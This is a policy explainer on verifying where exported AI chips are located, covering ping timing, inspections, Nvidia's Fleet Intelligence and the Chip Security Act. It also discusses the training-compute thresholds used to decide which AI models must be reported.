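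| Network topology | Nearby networks or radio transmitters indicate the position | About 50 to 500 m in most urban areas | Relies on infrastructure with poor security | No |
| Inventory software | A program on the server lists its chips and reports them | Depends on what the program measures | The owner controls the machine it runs on | No |
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits and checks the chips | Exact on the day of the visit | Needs staff, travel and permission | Yes |
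| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends selected chips to an inspector | Shows that the owner can obtain the chip | The chip could have come from anywhere | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | Depends on proof of where the camera is | The owner can stage the scene | No |

The most precise remote methods are the easiest to spoof. GPS can place a device within a few meters, but IAPS reports that equipment costing as little as $200 can fake the signals. Satellite reception is also poor in data centers. Topology methods usually need an added antenna, and they rely on public networks that were not designed to resist a cheating owner. IAPS would accept these methods from a company that is already under strict regulatory supervision and has a lot to lose by cheating. It would not rely on them for anyone with even a moderate incentive to cheat, which includes the people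 export officers worry about.

Feldgoise told Tavenner that every method except physical inspections and ping timing falls short on security, and that some also fail on verifiability or accuracy. Passing a mail-in or video check doesn't prove much, but these checks may still have some value as inexpensive requests for evidence, since a buyer that can't produce ten chips on demand would need to explain why.

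### How many chips an inspector has to check

An inspector can detect missing chips without checking every one. If 5 percent of an owner's chips are missing, each randomly chosen chip has a 95 percent chance of being present. The chance that 60 randomly chosen chips are all present is 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 4.6 percent. So checking 60 chips reveals at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time.

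For other cases, dividing three by the share of chips that are missing gives the approximate number of checks needed for the same 95 percent chance. If 1 percent are missing, the inspector needs about 300 checks, and if 0.1 percent are missing, about 3,000. The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. If the roughly 50,000 unexplained GPUs among Megaspeed's 136,000 were missing, ten random checks against the full import list would have had a 99 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

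The arithmetic holds only if the inspector chooses the chips from a list the owner can't edit, because an owner who picks the sample will pick chips that are there. The owner must also have no time to bring chips back or borrow replacements, so the inspector should name the serial numbers on arrival. Chips sit in servers, often eight together, and thieves and smugglers move whole servers. Checking 60 chips from eight servers is therefore closer to eight independent checks than to 60, so the inspector should sample servers and check one chip in each.

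A small sample is also much better at showing that chips are missing than how many. If three of 60 chips are missing, the true share could plausibly be from 1 to 14 percent, or 1,000 to 14,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000. An official would have to check many more chips to narrow that range.

Each owner needs a separate sample. Checking sixty chips from around the world might confirm that smuggling exists, which officials already know, but they would learn almost nothing about any one company. For a thousand owners, the same test takes 60,000 checks at a thousand or more sites. Remote checks were invented for this kind of workload.

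### What CSET's simulation found

CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modeling the cost of ping timing and physical inspections and the number of diverted chips each would be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than ping timing in any scenario.

At an assumed $5,000 per visit, inspecting a thousand sites once would cost $5 million, and a second round would cost about as much again. Ping timing needs a network of landmarks before it can check even one chip, but each extra check then takes only a few small messages. CSET concludes that ping timing also scales better as companies deploy more chips.

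Cost estimates for such a system differ, and they cover somewhat different designs. In 2024, IAPS estimated that a software-only version could be set up and maintained for several years for less than $1 million. It had in mind a simple anti-smuggling check that chip designers could try first on the shipments most at risk. CSET, which calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", recommends a centralized system under government rules. According to the R Street Institute, CSET estimates that the landmark network would need between 39 and 500 servers.

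The simulation compares two ways of detecting chips, but it doesn't settle whether the government should build the system. Detected chips per dollar is a sensible measure for that comparison, though it leaves out what happens after detection. Unlike a timing signal, an inspector can photograph an empty rack, question the staff and collect evidence for a prosecution. CSET therefore wants physical inspections to follow up leads from the remote system. The simulation also doesn't show that ping timing is a better use of money than, say, more investigators or export officers abroad.

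CSET prefers location verification but says it has "significant shortcomings" that limit its net value and get too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the extra cost would deter some smugglers but that nobody can know how many. R Street, citing the CSET report, notes that some controlled chips also lack the protected area that would hold the key and sign replies.

For the others, CSET considered three places to put the signing function. Building it into the circuits is the most secure option, but this can't be done for chips already sold. Ordinary software is the cheapest and least secure option. CSET recommends firmware, the low-level code that runs on the chip itself. Manufacturers can update it after sale, and it is harder to tamper with than ordinary software. Dalton thinks CSET picked firmware only as the least bad of the three. That may be true, but most engineering choices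 are like this when the best design can't be added to products already sold.

### When a chip does not reply

A successful reply to a ping is good evidence of a chip's location, but a missing reply is much harder to interpret. Smuggled chips will mostly produce missing replies, because a smuggler with servers in Shenzhen has no reason to connect them to a landmark. Officials using ping timing would then know only that nobody has confirmed the chips are outside China.

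A chip may fail to respond for many innocent reasons: it may be in a warehouse, broken, switched off, or on a network that its owner keeps off the internet for security. R Street notes that CSET also acknowledges the possibility of lost connections. If the system checked five million chips every month and one in a thousand failed to respond for an innocent reason, officials would get 5,000 false leads a month. They could reduce that number by allowing a grace period and by looking first for groups of servers that stop responding together, since a single unresponsive chip is rarely a sign of smuggling.

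If the system had required each chip in the alleged Super Micro scheme to reply every month from the buyer's declared site, thousands could have stopped replying by the summer of 2025, months before the indictment became public. The missed replies would at least have produced a list of serial numbers, though it is unclear how much time they would have saved, since BIS already had suspicions.

Such a list is only possible if someone knows where each chip is supposed to be. CSET therefore recommends making one body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, responsible for knowing where every chip should be and verifying that it is there, even after several resales. If each exporter were responsible for its own sales instead, responsibility could get lost when a reseller closes down or a server changes hands for the third time. CSET also recommends that a third party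 certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers, because a company that sells the chips has a conflict of interest in deciding whether they are missing.

At first, CSET would let companies choose any method that meets its four criteria. BIS could then compare the results and either require particular methods or keep the flexible approach. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, an IAPS report by Avellar, also offers a menu of methods, chosen because companies or officials could put them in place in about a year. A trial period makes sense because only real use will show how often chips fail to respond for innocent reasons, and that rate largely determines whether BIS would get useful leads or mostly complaints about broken servers.

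An older objection is that even a correct location reveals too little about how a chip is being used. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, from May 2025, argues that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. It also calls real-time tracking infeasible at scale. CSET's work has weakened the feasibility claim, at least for periodic checks that only need to identify the country. The claim about users is correct, because a location check, like a registry, can't show who is renting a chip.

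### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that does part of this. In December 2025 it announced an optional service for monitoring a customer's GPUs, mainly to catch overheating, faults and wasted capacity. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends readings to an Nvidia cloud service, where the customer can see its chips on a dashboard, grouped by data center. The agent can't change how the chips work, and Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects.

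The service, Fleet Intelligence, is now generally available and free. To check that a chip is genuine, its agent asks the GPU for measurements of its own configuration, which the GPU signs with a certificate stored on the device, according to a technical introduction from Nvidia. Nvidia's attestation service compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or on demand. They confirm a chip's identity and show whether anyone has altered its firmware, but they don't by themselves establish where the chip is. The system assesses whether chips are at authorized sites using server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

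On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the Fleet Intelligence software for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are newer cloud companies, many of which specialize in renting out AI chips. Customers will use it to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after shipment. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a reseller with a hub in Malaysia said it would gladly promise to install the software if this helped its customers get approval for GPUs. If more buyers think that way, the software could spread quickly without a law requiring it.

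Fleet Intelligence still covers only slightly more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. It can report an inventory of Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, but it offers signed attestation, which confirms cryptographically that each chip is genuine, only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The new requirement also covers only one kind of customer, so a university, an ordinary company or a broker posing as either would not have to install anything.

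A more basic weakness is that the agent runs on a machine the customer controls. CSET faults inventory tools for poor security, and Fleet Intelligence began as one. The signed attestation and timing data make it stronger than a list of serial numbers, but its value against a determined smuggler depends on how firmly the attestation is tied to the timing data. If a signature proves that the chip is genuine and a separate measurement shows that some server is in Singapore, the two together still do not prove that the chip is in Singapore. Ping timing avoids this problem because it times the signed reply itself. Nvidia also runs the service, which is the conflict of interest that CSET wanted to avoid.

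Nvidia has sounded less willing to verify locations in the past. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could implement the location checks the bill would require. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026). In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia itself now requires some customers to verify locations, so "infeasible" is hard to defend for country-level checks, though "untested" is fairer.

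The best-known use in the field is at Alphabet, Google's parent. Two sources told Reuters that the company tracks its own AI chips across its data centers with a similar technique, to guard against theft and other security breaches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. This suggests that the technique works with large numbers of chips. But Alphabet owns the chips, the buildings and the network, and has no reason to falsify the results. An export control system would have to work on machines whose owners may have spent a lot of money trying to defeat it.

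### Whether location checks make chips less secure

Dalton's main objection is that a location system could weaken the chips' own security. It would give attackers two new targets. One is the trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the chip that protects customers' data even if the rest of the computer is compromised. It also holds the keys that would sign location replies. Dalton argues that opening a communication path to this area would put customers' data at risk and defeat the purpose of sealing it off. The other target is the network of landmark servers. Attackers could flood the servers with traffic until they stopped working, or interfere with the delays the servers measure.

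A chip doesn't need its own internet connection for a location check. Nvidia's newer chips already sign evidence about themselves, and an agent on the host computer sends it to Nvidia over the internet. A location check can work the same way, with the host passing a random number to the chip and returning the chip's signature. Software experts said location verification was possible without compromising security, according to a Reuters report relayed by The Decoder.

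New firmware would still put new code in the most sensitive part of the chip, and a mistake there could affect every chip that received the update. The safest design would only accept a fixed-length number and return a signature. Outside researchers could examine code that small and try to break it before it was widely installed, and CSET's trial period would give them time to do so. Dalton is right that research on feasibility is further along than research on security.

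The landmarks pose less danger to customers. They send random numbers and receive signatures, so an attacker who took one over could not reach the models or data on the chips, but could stop checks or report false distances. Using several landmarks with different operators would make false results easier to spot. An attack that took down the whole network would leave officials with millions of missing replies and no way to tell which ones mattered, so the rules should not automatically punish owners when a reply is missing.

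This matters even more if a failed check can disable a chip. In 2024, IAPS discussed "region locking", in which a chip that couldn't verify its location would stop working or slow down. Anyone who gained control of this function could shut down a hospital's computers or a rival's data center. Location checks don't require it, because a server can time a chip's reply without being able to switch the chip off. When Nvidia introduced its service in 2025, it said that its GPUs had no kill switches, backdoors or hardware tracking technology.

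*The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the proposed law "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the passage it quotes says only that the law may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, so a manufacturer could still add one. China's cybersecurity agency has already questioned Nvidia about backdoors, so foreign buyers may want a firmer promise and code they can inspect themselves.

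## Requiring location checks by law: the Chip Security Act

Nvidia chose which customers must run its tracking software and is free to drop the requirement. The Chip Security Act would make some kind of check a legal condition of exporting AI chips. As of December 9, 2026, Congress was close to passing the bill, but it had not become law. The bill changed a great deal in the 19 months after its introduction. The first version would have required location verification on every exported AI chip within 180 days. Later versions would let the Commerce Department choose among several kinds of check, some of which need no new technology.

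### How the act got into the defense bill

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the first version, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), on May 8, 2025. Eight House members from both parties introduced a House bill a week later, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, led the group, which included Foster. By July, a House draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), had extended the main deadline to one year and added a list of acceptable checks.

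The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the bill 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Prosecutors had unsealed the Super Micro indictment a week earlier, which gave the effort new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). On June 28, Huizenga offered another revision as an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Congress passes a defense bill nearly every year, so members like to attach measures that might not otherwise get a vote.

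Support grew after the revelations about Huang and Megaspeed. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The negotiated defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), came out on December 8. It takes language from the Chip Security Act and two related bills, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the chip security part would set new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote that week. The Senate and the president would also have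 to approve the bill.

The June amendment is the best guide to how those requirements might work, but negotiators may have changed some of its deadlines and exceptions before December.

The AI Overwatch Act, one of two related bills, would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. The other, the MATCH Act, would push American allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China, with an exemption for foreign companies' existing factories there, according to Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026). McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that the legislation would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips. A later administration could drop BIS's November rule on its own, but it would need Congress to repeal a statute.

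### Which chips and which checks

The May 2025 bill identified chips by the codes that BIS uses to classify exports. Code 3A090 covers the most powerful AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Codes 3A001.z and 4A003.z cover equally powerful products that BIS lists under another heading. The bill also included any successor codes, so BIS could not remove a chip from the law by renumbering it. The June amendment lets Commerce leave out gaming cards and other chips that were not designed or marketed for AI data centers, and its requirements do not apply to chips inside the United States.

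The duty applies when someone exports a chip, ships it from one foreign country to another or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip already abroad would seem to come under the rule only when it next moves or changes hands, and smugglers will not report this to Commerce. The millions of chips sold before the rule would therefore remain outside it for years unless Commerce found another way to cover them.

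In the May 2025 bill a "chip security mechanism" could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical security measure, as long as it verified location. The July 2025 draft gave four examples:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site that the exporter's license names;
- periodic declarations by an American-headquartered company or its subsidiary that all its chips are accounted for, if it keeps continuous and secure control of them;
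- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server;
- any other method that Commerce finds can verify a chip's location with significant confidence.

Commerce decides which of these an exporter must use. Under the June amendment, it may set different checks for different regions and companies. It would not have to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, so ping timing would probably run in firmware or software.

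The declarations make sense for a company such as Microsoft, which runs its own data centers abroad and has a lot to lose from a false statement. But the June amendment also lets Commerce accept declarations from any other "entity" it considers reliable. The conditions about secure control, repair and disposal mention only American-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries, so it is unclear whether a foreign cloud company would have to meet them. Company-1, the alleged front in the Super Micro case, would have been willing to sign a declaration. It is hard to know whether Commerce would have considered it reliable in 2024, but it appeared to be an ordinary customer.

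### How the duties changed

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the main passages of the March 2026 committee version, so readers can compare the bill's wording across versions.

| Provision | May 2025 Senate bill | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checks required | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year, as far as consistent with Commerce's own recommendations |
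| What the check must verify | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" | Same as March |
| Reports to BIS | Required when a license holder has credible information about diversion or tampering | Required when a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted | Commerce may require them when a check fails |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Due in one year | Due in two years | Due in two years, then yearly for three years |
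| Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Commerce must require them within two more years | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |
| Government record of chips and their users | Optional | Optional | Optional |

The change in what a check must verify is partly an improvement, because ping timing is better at ruling out a country than at confirming an address. However, the May 2025 bill required a report if a chip went to the wrong user, even in the right country. The later check for "destinations of concern" might not catch a chip that moved from an approved buyer in Malaysia to a Chinese company's subsidiary also in Malaysia, although that transfer would break the export rules too.

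The reporting duty changed twice. Under the May 2025 bill, an exporter whose chip stopped replying might have had nothing to report, because a missing reply is hardly credible information that the chip is somewhere else. The March version required a report when a chip failed a check, after a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. Smuggled chips will mostly show up as missing replies, so this was probably the most useful sentence in the bill. The June amendment kept the sentence but changed "includes" to "may include", which would let Commerce require checks without requiring anyone to tell BIS that a chip had failed one.

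### The studies and their cost

Under the June amendment, Commerce would start its first study on the day the bill became law. It would have 210 days to identify possible mechanisms, analyze their costs and recommend a set that was effective, technically feasible and cost-effective. Its report to Congress would also include a timetable and any recommendations for relaxing export controls on chips with the mechanisms.

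The later study of stronger mechanisms would examine how well each method resists tampering, whether it slows the chip down and whether it creates new security holes. Commerce would also have to estimate the cost of defeating the method on a large scale, which would help in judging how well it would deter smuggling. Smugglers will readily pay $50 per chip to defeat a check, but a cost of $10,000 per chip may lead many small resellers to stop smuggling.

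The May 2025 bill would also have required Commerce to study workload verification (checking what computation a chip performs) and ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. Neither appears in the June list of topics, although Commerce could still study them under a clause that covers any other appropriate method. The bill is therefore now more narrowly focused on catching smugglers and would do little to support a future treaty on how countries use their chips.

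The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, examined the March version in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). CBO expects the bill to add work for ten full-time BIS employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. They would write the regulations, process licenses, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports, but CBO does not list following up failed checks among their tasks. Innocent failures among five million chips could alone bring 5,000 reports a month, or 500 per employee if all ten worked on nothing else.

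CBO also found that the bill's mandate on private companies would cost less than $214 million a year, the legal threshold for a large mandate. That finding covers only the cost to companies without licenses of giving Commerce information when it asks. It excludes the cost of location checks, because exporters already need licenses for these chips and CBO doesn't count new license conditions as mandates.

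### Supporters and opponents

The sponsors present the bill as a way to sell more chips safely. Senator Tom Cotton argued that better security would let the United States keep expanding access to its technology, according to his office's *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries*. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, put more weight on keeping exported chips away from the Chinese military, in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The sponsors offer industry easier exports in return for closer tracking, but the bill would require only the tracking. Commerce would have to send Congress any recommendations it had for looser controls, though it would not have to make any.

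Advocacy groups have lobbied for the bill too. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) urged committee members to vote for it, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund supports it as a way to tighten control of advanced AI. Some companies that sell location-verification technology also back it. They know more than most about whether the technology works, but a legal requirement would create much of their market, so their assurances deserve the same suspicion as the chipmakers' doubts.

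The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents companies that would have to install the location checks and might lose sales, doubts that the checks are feasible. This was a reasonable objection to the May 2025 bill, which would have required every exported chip to have location verification within six months. The objection is much weaker against the later versions, which accept audits as a check, because auditors have long counted equipment in warehouses. Every version also limits Commerce to techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law. The association could still argue that Commerce might choose badly, or that a method that works on 100,000 chips will fail on five million.

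In November, Newsroom America relayed Foster's account of a private assurance to the contrary from Nvidia. The account isn't strong evidence on its own, because Foster sponsors the bill and Nvidia never put the assurance in writing. Nvidia's decision later that month to require tracking software from some overseas customers is better evidence, because it is something the company did. Neither shows that the checks would work against an owner trying to cheat.

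### Whether "periodic" audits are too weak

Rehman, who admits having no legal experience, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman points out that nuclear inspectors make surprise visits as well as scheduled ones.

The word "periodic" would allow inspections by appointment every January, but it would also allow surprise visits, so Commerce could require those by regulation without going back to Congress. The sales contract would have to guarantee access, since an American auditor can't enter a data center in Kuala Lumpur without permission.

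Surprise matters more in an audit when the owner can bring missing equipment back. Chips that a smuggler has sold in Shenzhen rarely come back, so even an audit with a month's notice should find them missing. The owner's best response would be to borrow similar servers or fill the racks with fakes. An auditor who only reads labels could miss this, but one who has each chip sign a random number with its built-in key would find that the borrowed chips were the wrong ones. An owner who keeps servers at an undeclared site nearby, however, could return them in time for an announced audit. If the audit had a fixed annual date, such an owner could keep servers away for six months with no chance of a visit in that time, but if visits had a one in twelve chance of happening each month, the chance would be about 41 percent.

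Commerce should require both short notice and a cryptographic identity check. If it can require only one, the identity check would probably catch more smuggling. The declarations are a bigger weakness than the word "periodic" because they may not involve an outside visitor.

### Whether the deadlines are too long

Rehman also objects to the timetable. If the June deadlines survived and the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the first checks would be due by the end of 2027. The study of stronger mechanisms would be due a year later, and Commerce could take until the end of 2030 to require them. The May 2025 schedule would have set that last deadline a year sooner.

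Epoch AI estimates that 466,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, or about 233,000 a year. At that pace, smugglers would move almost 120,000 chips in the extra 185 days before the first checks. The rule would stop only some of them, and the pace may have changed since the arrests of 2026, so the number of chips smuggled because of the delay is smaller than this, or at least very uncertain.

One year is a short time for officials to write the rule. Commerce would have to publish proposed regulations within 270 days, leaving 95 days to collect public comments, revise the text and issue the final rule. The checks would have to be required by the same day the final rule is due, so exporters might get no time to prepare. In the IAPS report, Avellar looked for methods that could be in place in about a year, which suggests that the first deadline is tight but possible. However, it would be unwise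 to rush new code into the most sensitive part of a chip to save a few months.

The later deadlines are harder to defend. Because the first checks may use only techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law, a better method invented in 2027 might have to wait for the second round. Rehman notes that nothing prevents Commerce from finishing early. BIS can also attach conditions to export licenses under existing law. The June amendment does not penalize the department for finishing late.

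### Decisions left to the Commerce Department

Most of what determines whether the law catches smugglers would be up to the Commerce Department:

1. It must decide which buyers get which checks. A declaration may be enough for an American company's own data center in Japan, but a new reseller in Malaysia should face signed location checks and surprise audits.
2. It must set how often the checks happen and what counts as passing. A monthly check that only excludes China would be cheap, while confirming a particular building would need an inspector or a landmark server nearby.
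3. It must decide whether anyone has to report a failed check, who that is and how long they have to repair the fault first. A grace period of two weeks would allow for most broken network connections, but six months would give a smuggler time to close the company.
4. It may keep a record of every exported chip, with its location and current user. Rehman would make this compulsory. It would amount to a chip registry for exports, and without one officials may know where a chip is but not where it should be. The June amendment would let Commerce demand information for the record from designers, distributors and even the people who guard the chips, where the May 2025 bill covered only license holders.
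5. It must decide how much to rely on data from the companies that sell the chips, which have an interest in not finding any missing.
6. It may waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness, are inconsistent with national security and other export powers have not dealt with the problem of competing foreign chips. Under the June amendment it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

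### Signs that the rule is working

The share of exported chips whose location somebody has confirmed in the past three months would be a better figure for Commerce to publish than the number of declarations filed, which would be the easiest to publish but the least useful. The share should be broken down by confirmation method, so that a signed reply doesn't count the same as a company's own statement.

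A working system should also report some failed checks. If an exporter has a million chips abroad and one in a thousand stops responding for innocent reasons each month, it should see about 1,000 failed checks a month. An exporter that reports none is probably not checking, or its software counts a missing response as a pass. Commerce should then look at how many failures remain unexplained after the grace period and how many of those lead to a visit, a refused license or a prosecution. Thousands of reports and no visits would mean that exporters were filing paperwork that Commerce did not investigate.

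BIS could test the system by asking a cooperative data center to disconnect 20 servers without telling the exporter, then measuring how long the report took to arrive. It could also hire engineers to try to fake the location of a few chips. These tests would cost very little compared with the chips, and they would reveal problems that don't appear on compliance forms.

Prices in China offer some outside evidence of whether the checks work. Resellers there openly advertise smuggled chips, and effective checks should make those chips scarcer and raise their price relative to the same chips elsewhere. The price could also rise because Chinese companies wanted more computing power, or fall because Huawei's chips improved, so Commerce would have to consider it alongside the number of sellers and the results of its own tests.

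## Deciding which models must be reported

Even if officials knew where every AI chip was, they would still have to ask developers what they were building. A reporting law therefore needs a test for which models a company must report. Most such laws use training compute, partly because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do.

### Estimating training compute

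The most direct method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into useful work. In large training runs it is often around 40 percent, because chips spend time waiting for data from each other. At that utilization, a chip rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the speed of an H100, would do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in that time would take about 32,000 chips, which would cost about $1.1 billion at the H100's launch price. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 3,200 chips.

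The other method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are short pieces of text. For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta also reported using about 31 million hours of H100 time, which gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP if utilization was 40 percent. The two estimates are within 20 percent of each other.

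Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 671 billion would give a figure 18 times too high and wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. Chip-hours give a better estimate of the compute used in that stage.

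Outsiders often have neither set of numbers. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it on models with known compute. Epoch doesn't use it for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because their scores also depend on the compute they use to work through a problem at length before answering. Some models fall almost exactly on a threshold. Epoch calculated 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Inflection-2.5 but listed it at 10²⁵ because it beat an older model trained with that much. A developer can easily settle such cases from its own logs, but a regulator looking for companies that failed to report doesn't have those logs.

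### The thresholds and how many models exceed them

| Rule | Threshold | What it counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | All compute used to train a general-purpose model | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | The original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Compute used to train the model | Revoked in January 2025 |
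| US AI diffusion framework | 10²⁶ operations | Compute used to train a model whose weights a company wants to export | Dropped |

In the EU, a model that crosses the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", but the developer can contest this. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because many businesses use it. California's SB 53 adds a test of company size. A developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations has heavier duties if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue the previous year. SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026).

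Ansari notes that the executive order's separate threshold for clusters, 10²⁰ operations per second, applied only to those with very fast internal networks. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s, three times as many as are needed to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A company could therefore have trained a reportable model on a cluster below the reporting threshold.

In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might have been. Only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10²⁶, and the estimate for Claude was speculative. The numbers are probably much higher now. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (spring 2025) forecast 24 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2026 (90 percent range 12 to 38), and its growth rates imply about 77 above 10²⁵. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*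 (spring 2025) forecast about 30 above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch's forecast leaves out models that companies never announce. It also counts a model and its retrained versions only once, so a law that treated each version separately would cover far more.

A fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. If frontier training compute keeps doubling every six months, the largest run will grow tenfold every 20 months. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶. The AI Act allows such updates but has no formula for making them.

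A threshold set relative to the largest training run would need no updates. In Epoch's median forecast for 2030, only 11 notable models would use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, while a total of 235 models would be above 10²⁶. But a developer couldn't apply this test without knowing the size of its rivals' secret runs. A model that could help someone make a pathogen could also fall below the threshold when a rival trains a bigger one, even though it would be no less dangerous.

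### Whether compute works as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the main case for using compute. Compute correlates with a model's capabilities, developers know it early, and outsiders can check it to some extent. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also leaves out small companies and most academics. Heim and Koessler would use the threshold to choose which models to examine more closely, then test those models directly, because they don't think compute measures risk well enough to decide which safeguards a model needs. They would also update the threshold over time.

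Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail, mainly because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Hooker noted that small models often overtake much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, for example, outperformed Falcon 180B, which was released seven months earlier and used about five times as much training compute. Hooker would prefer thresholds that change as the field does, combined with other measures of risk.

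Both sides want thresholds to change and to be used alongside other evidence. They disagree mainly on whether compute is a good enough signal to use in the meantime. There is more evidence on this question now than there was in 2024.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. This supports Hooker's argument, but less strongly than it may appear to, because the estimate measures the cost of running models. Cheaper chips reduce that cost without changing how many operations training takes. Still, if the training compute needed for a given ability fell only threefold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about two years. The thresholds already miss some capable models. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3 and released in January 2025, matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics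 and coding tests with roughly a third of the compute that would trigger the EU's presumption.

**Reinforcement learning.** The best score on the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. Rules that count only the compute used in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, would miss much of this progress. SB 53 and the EU rules count compute from both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

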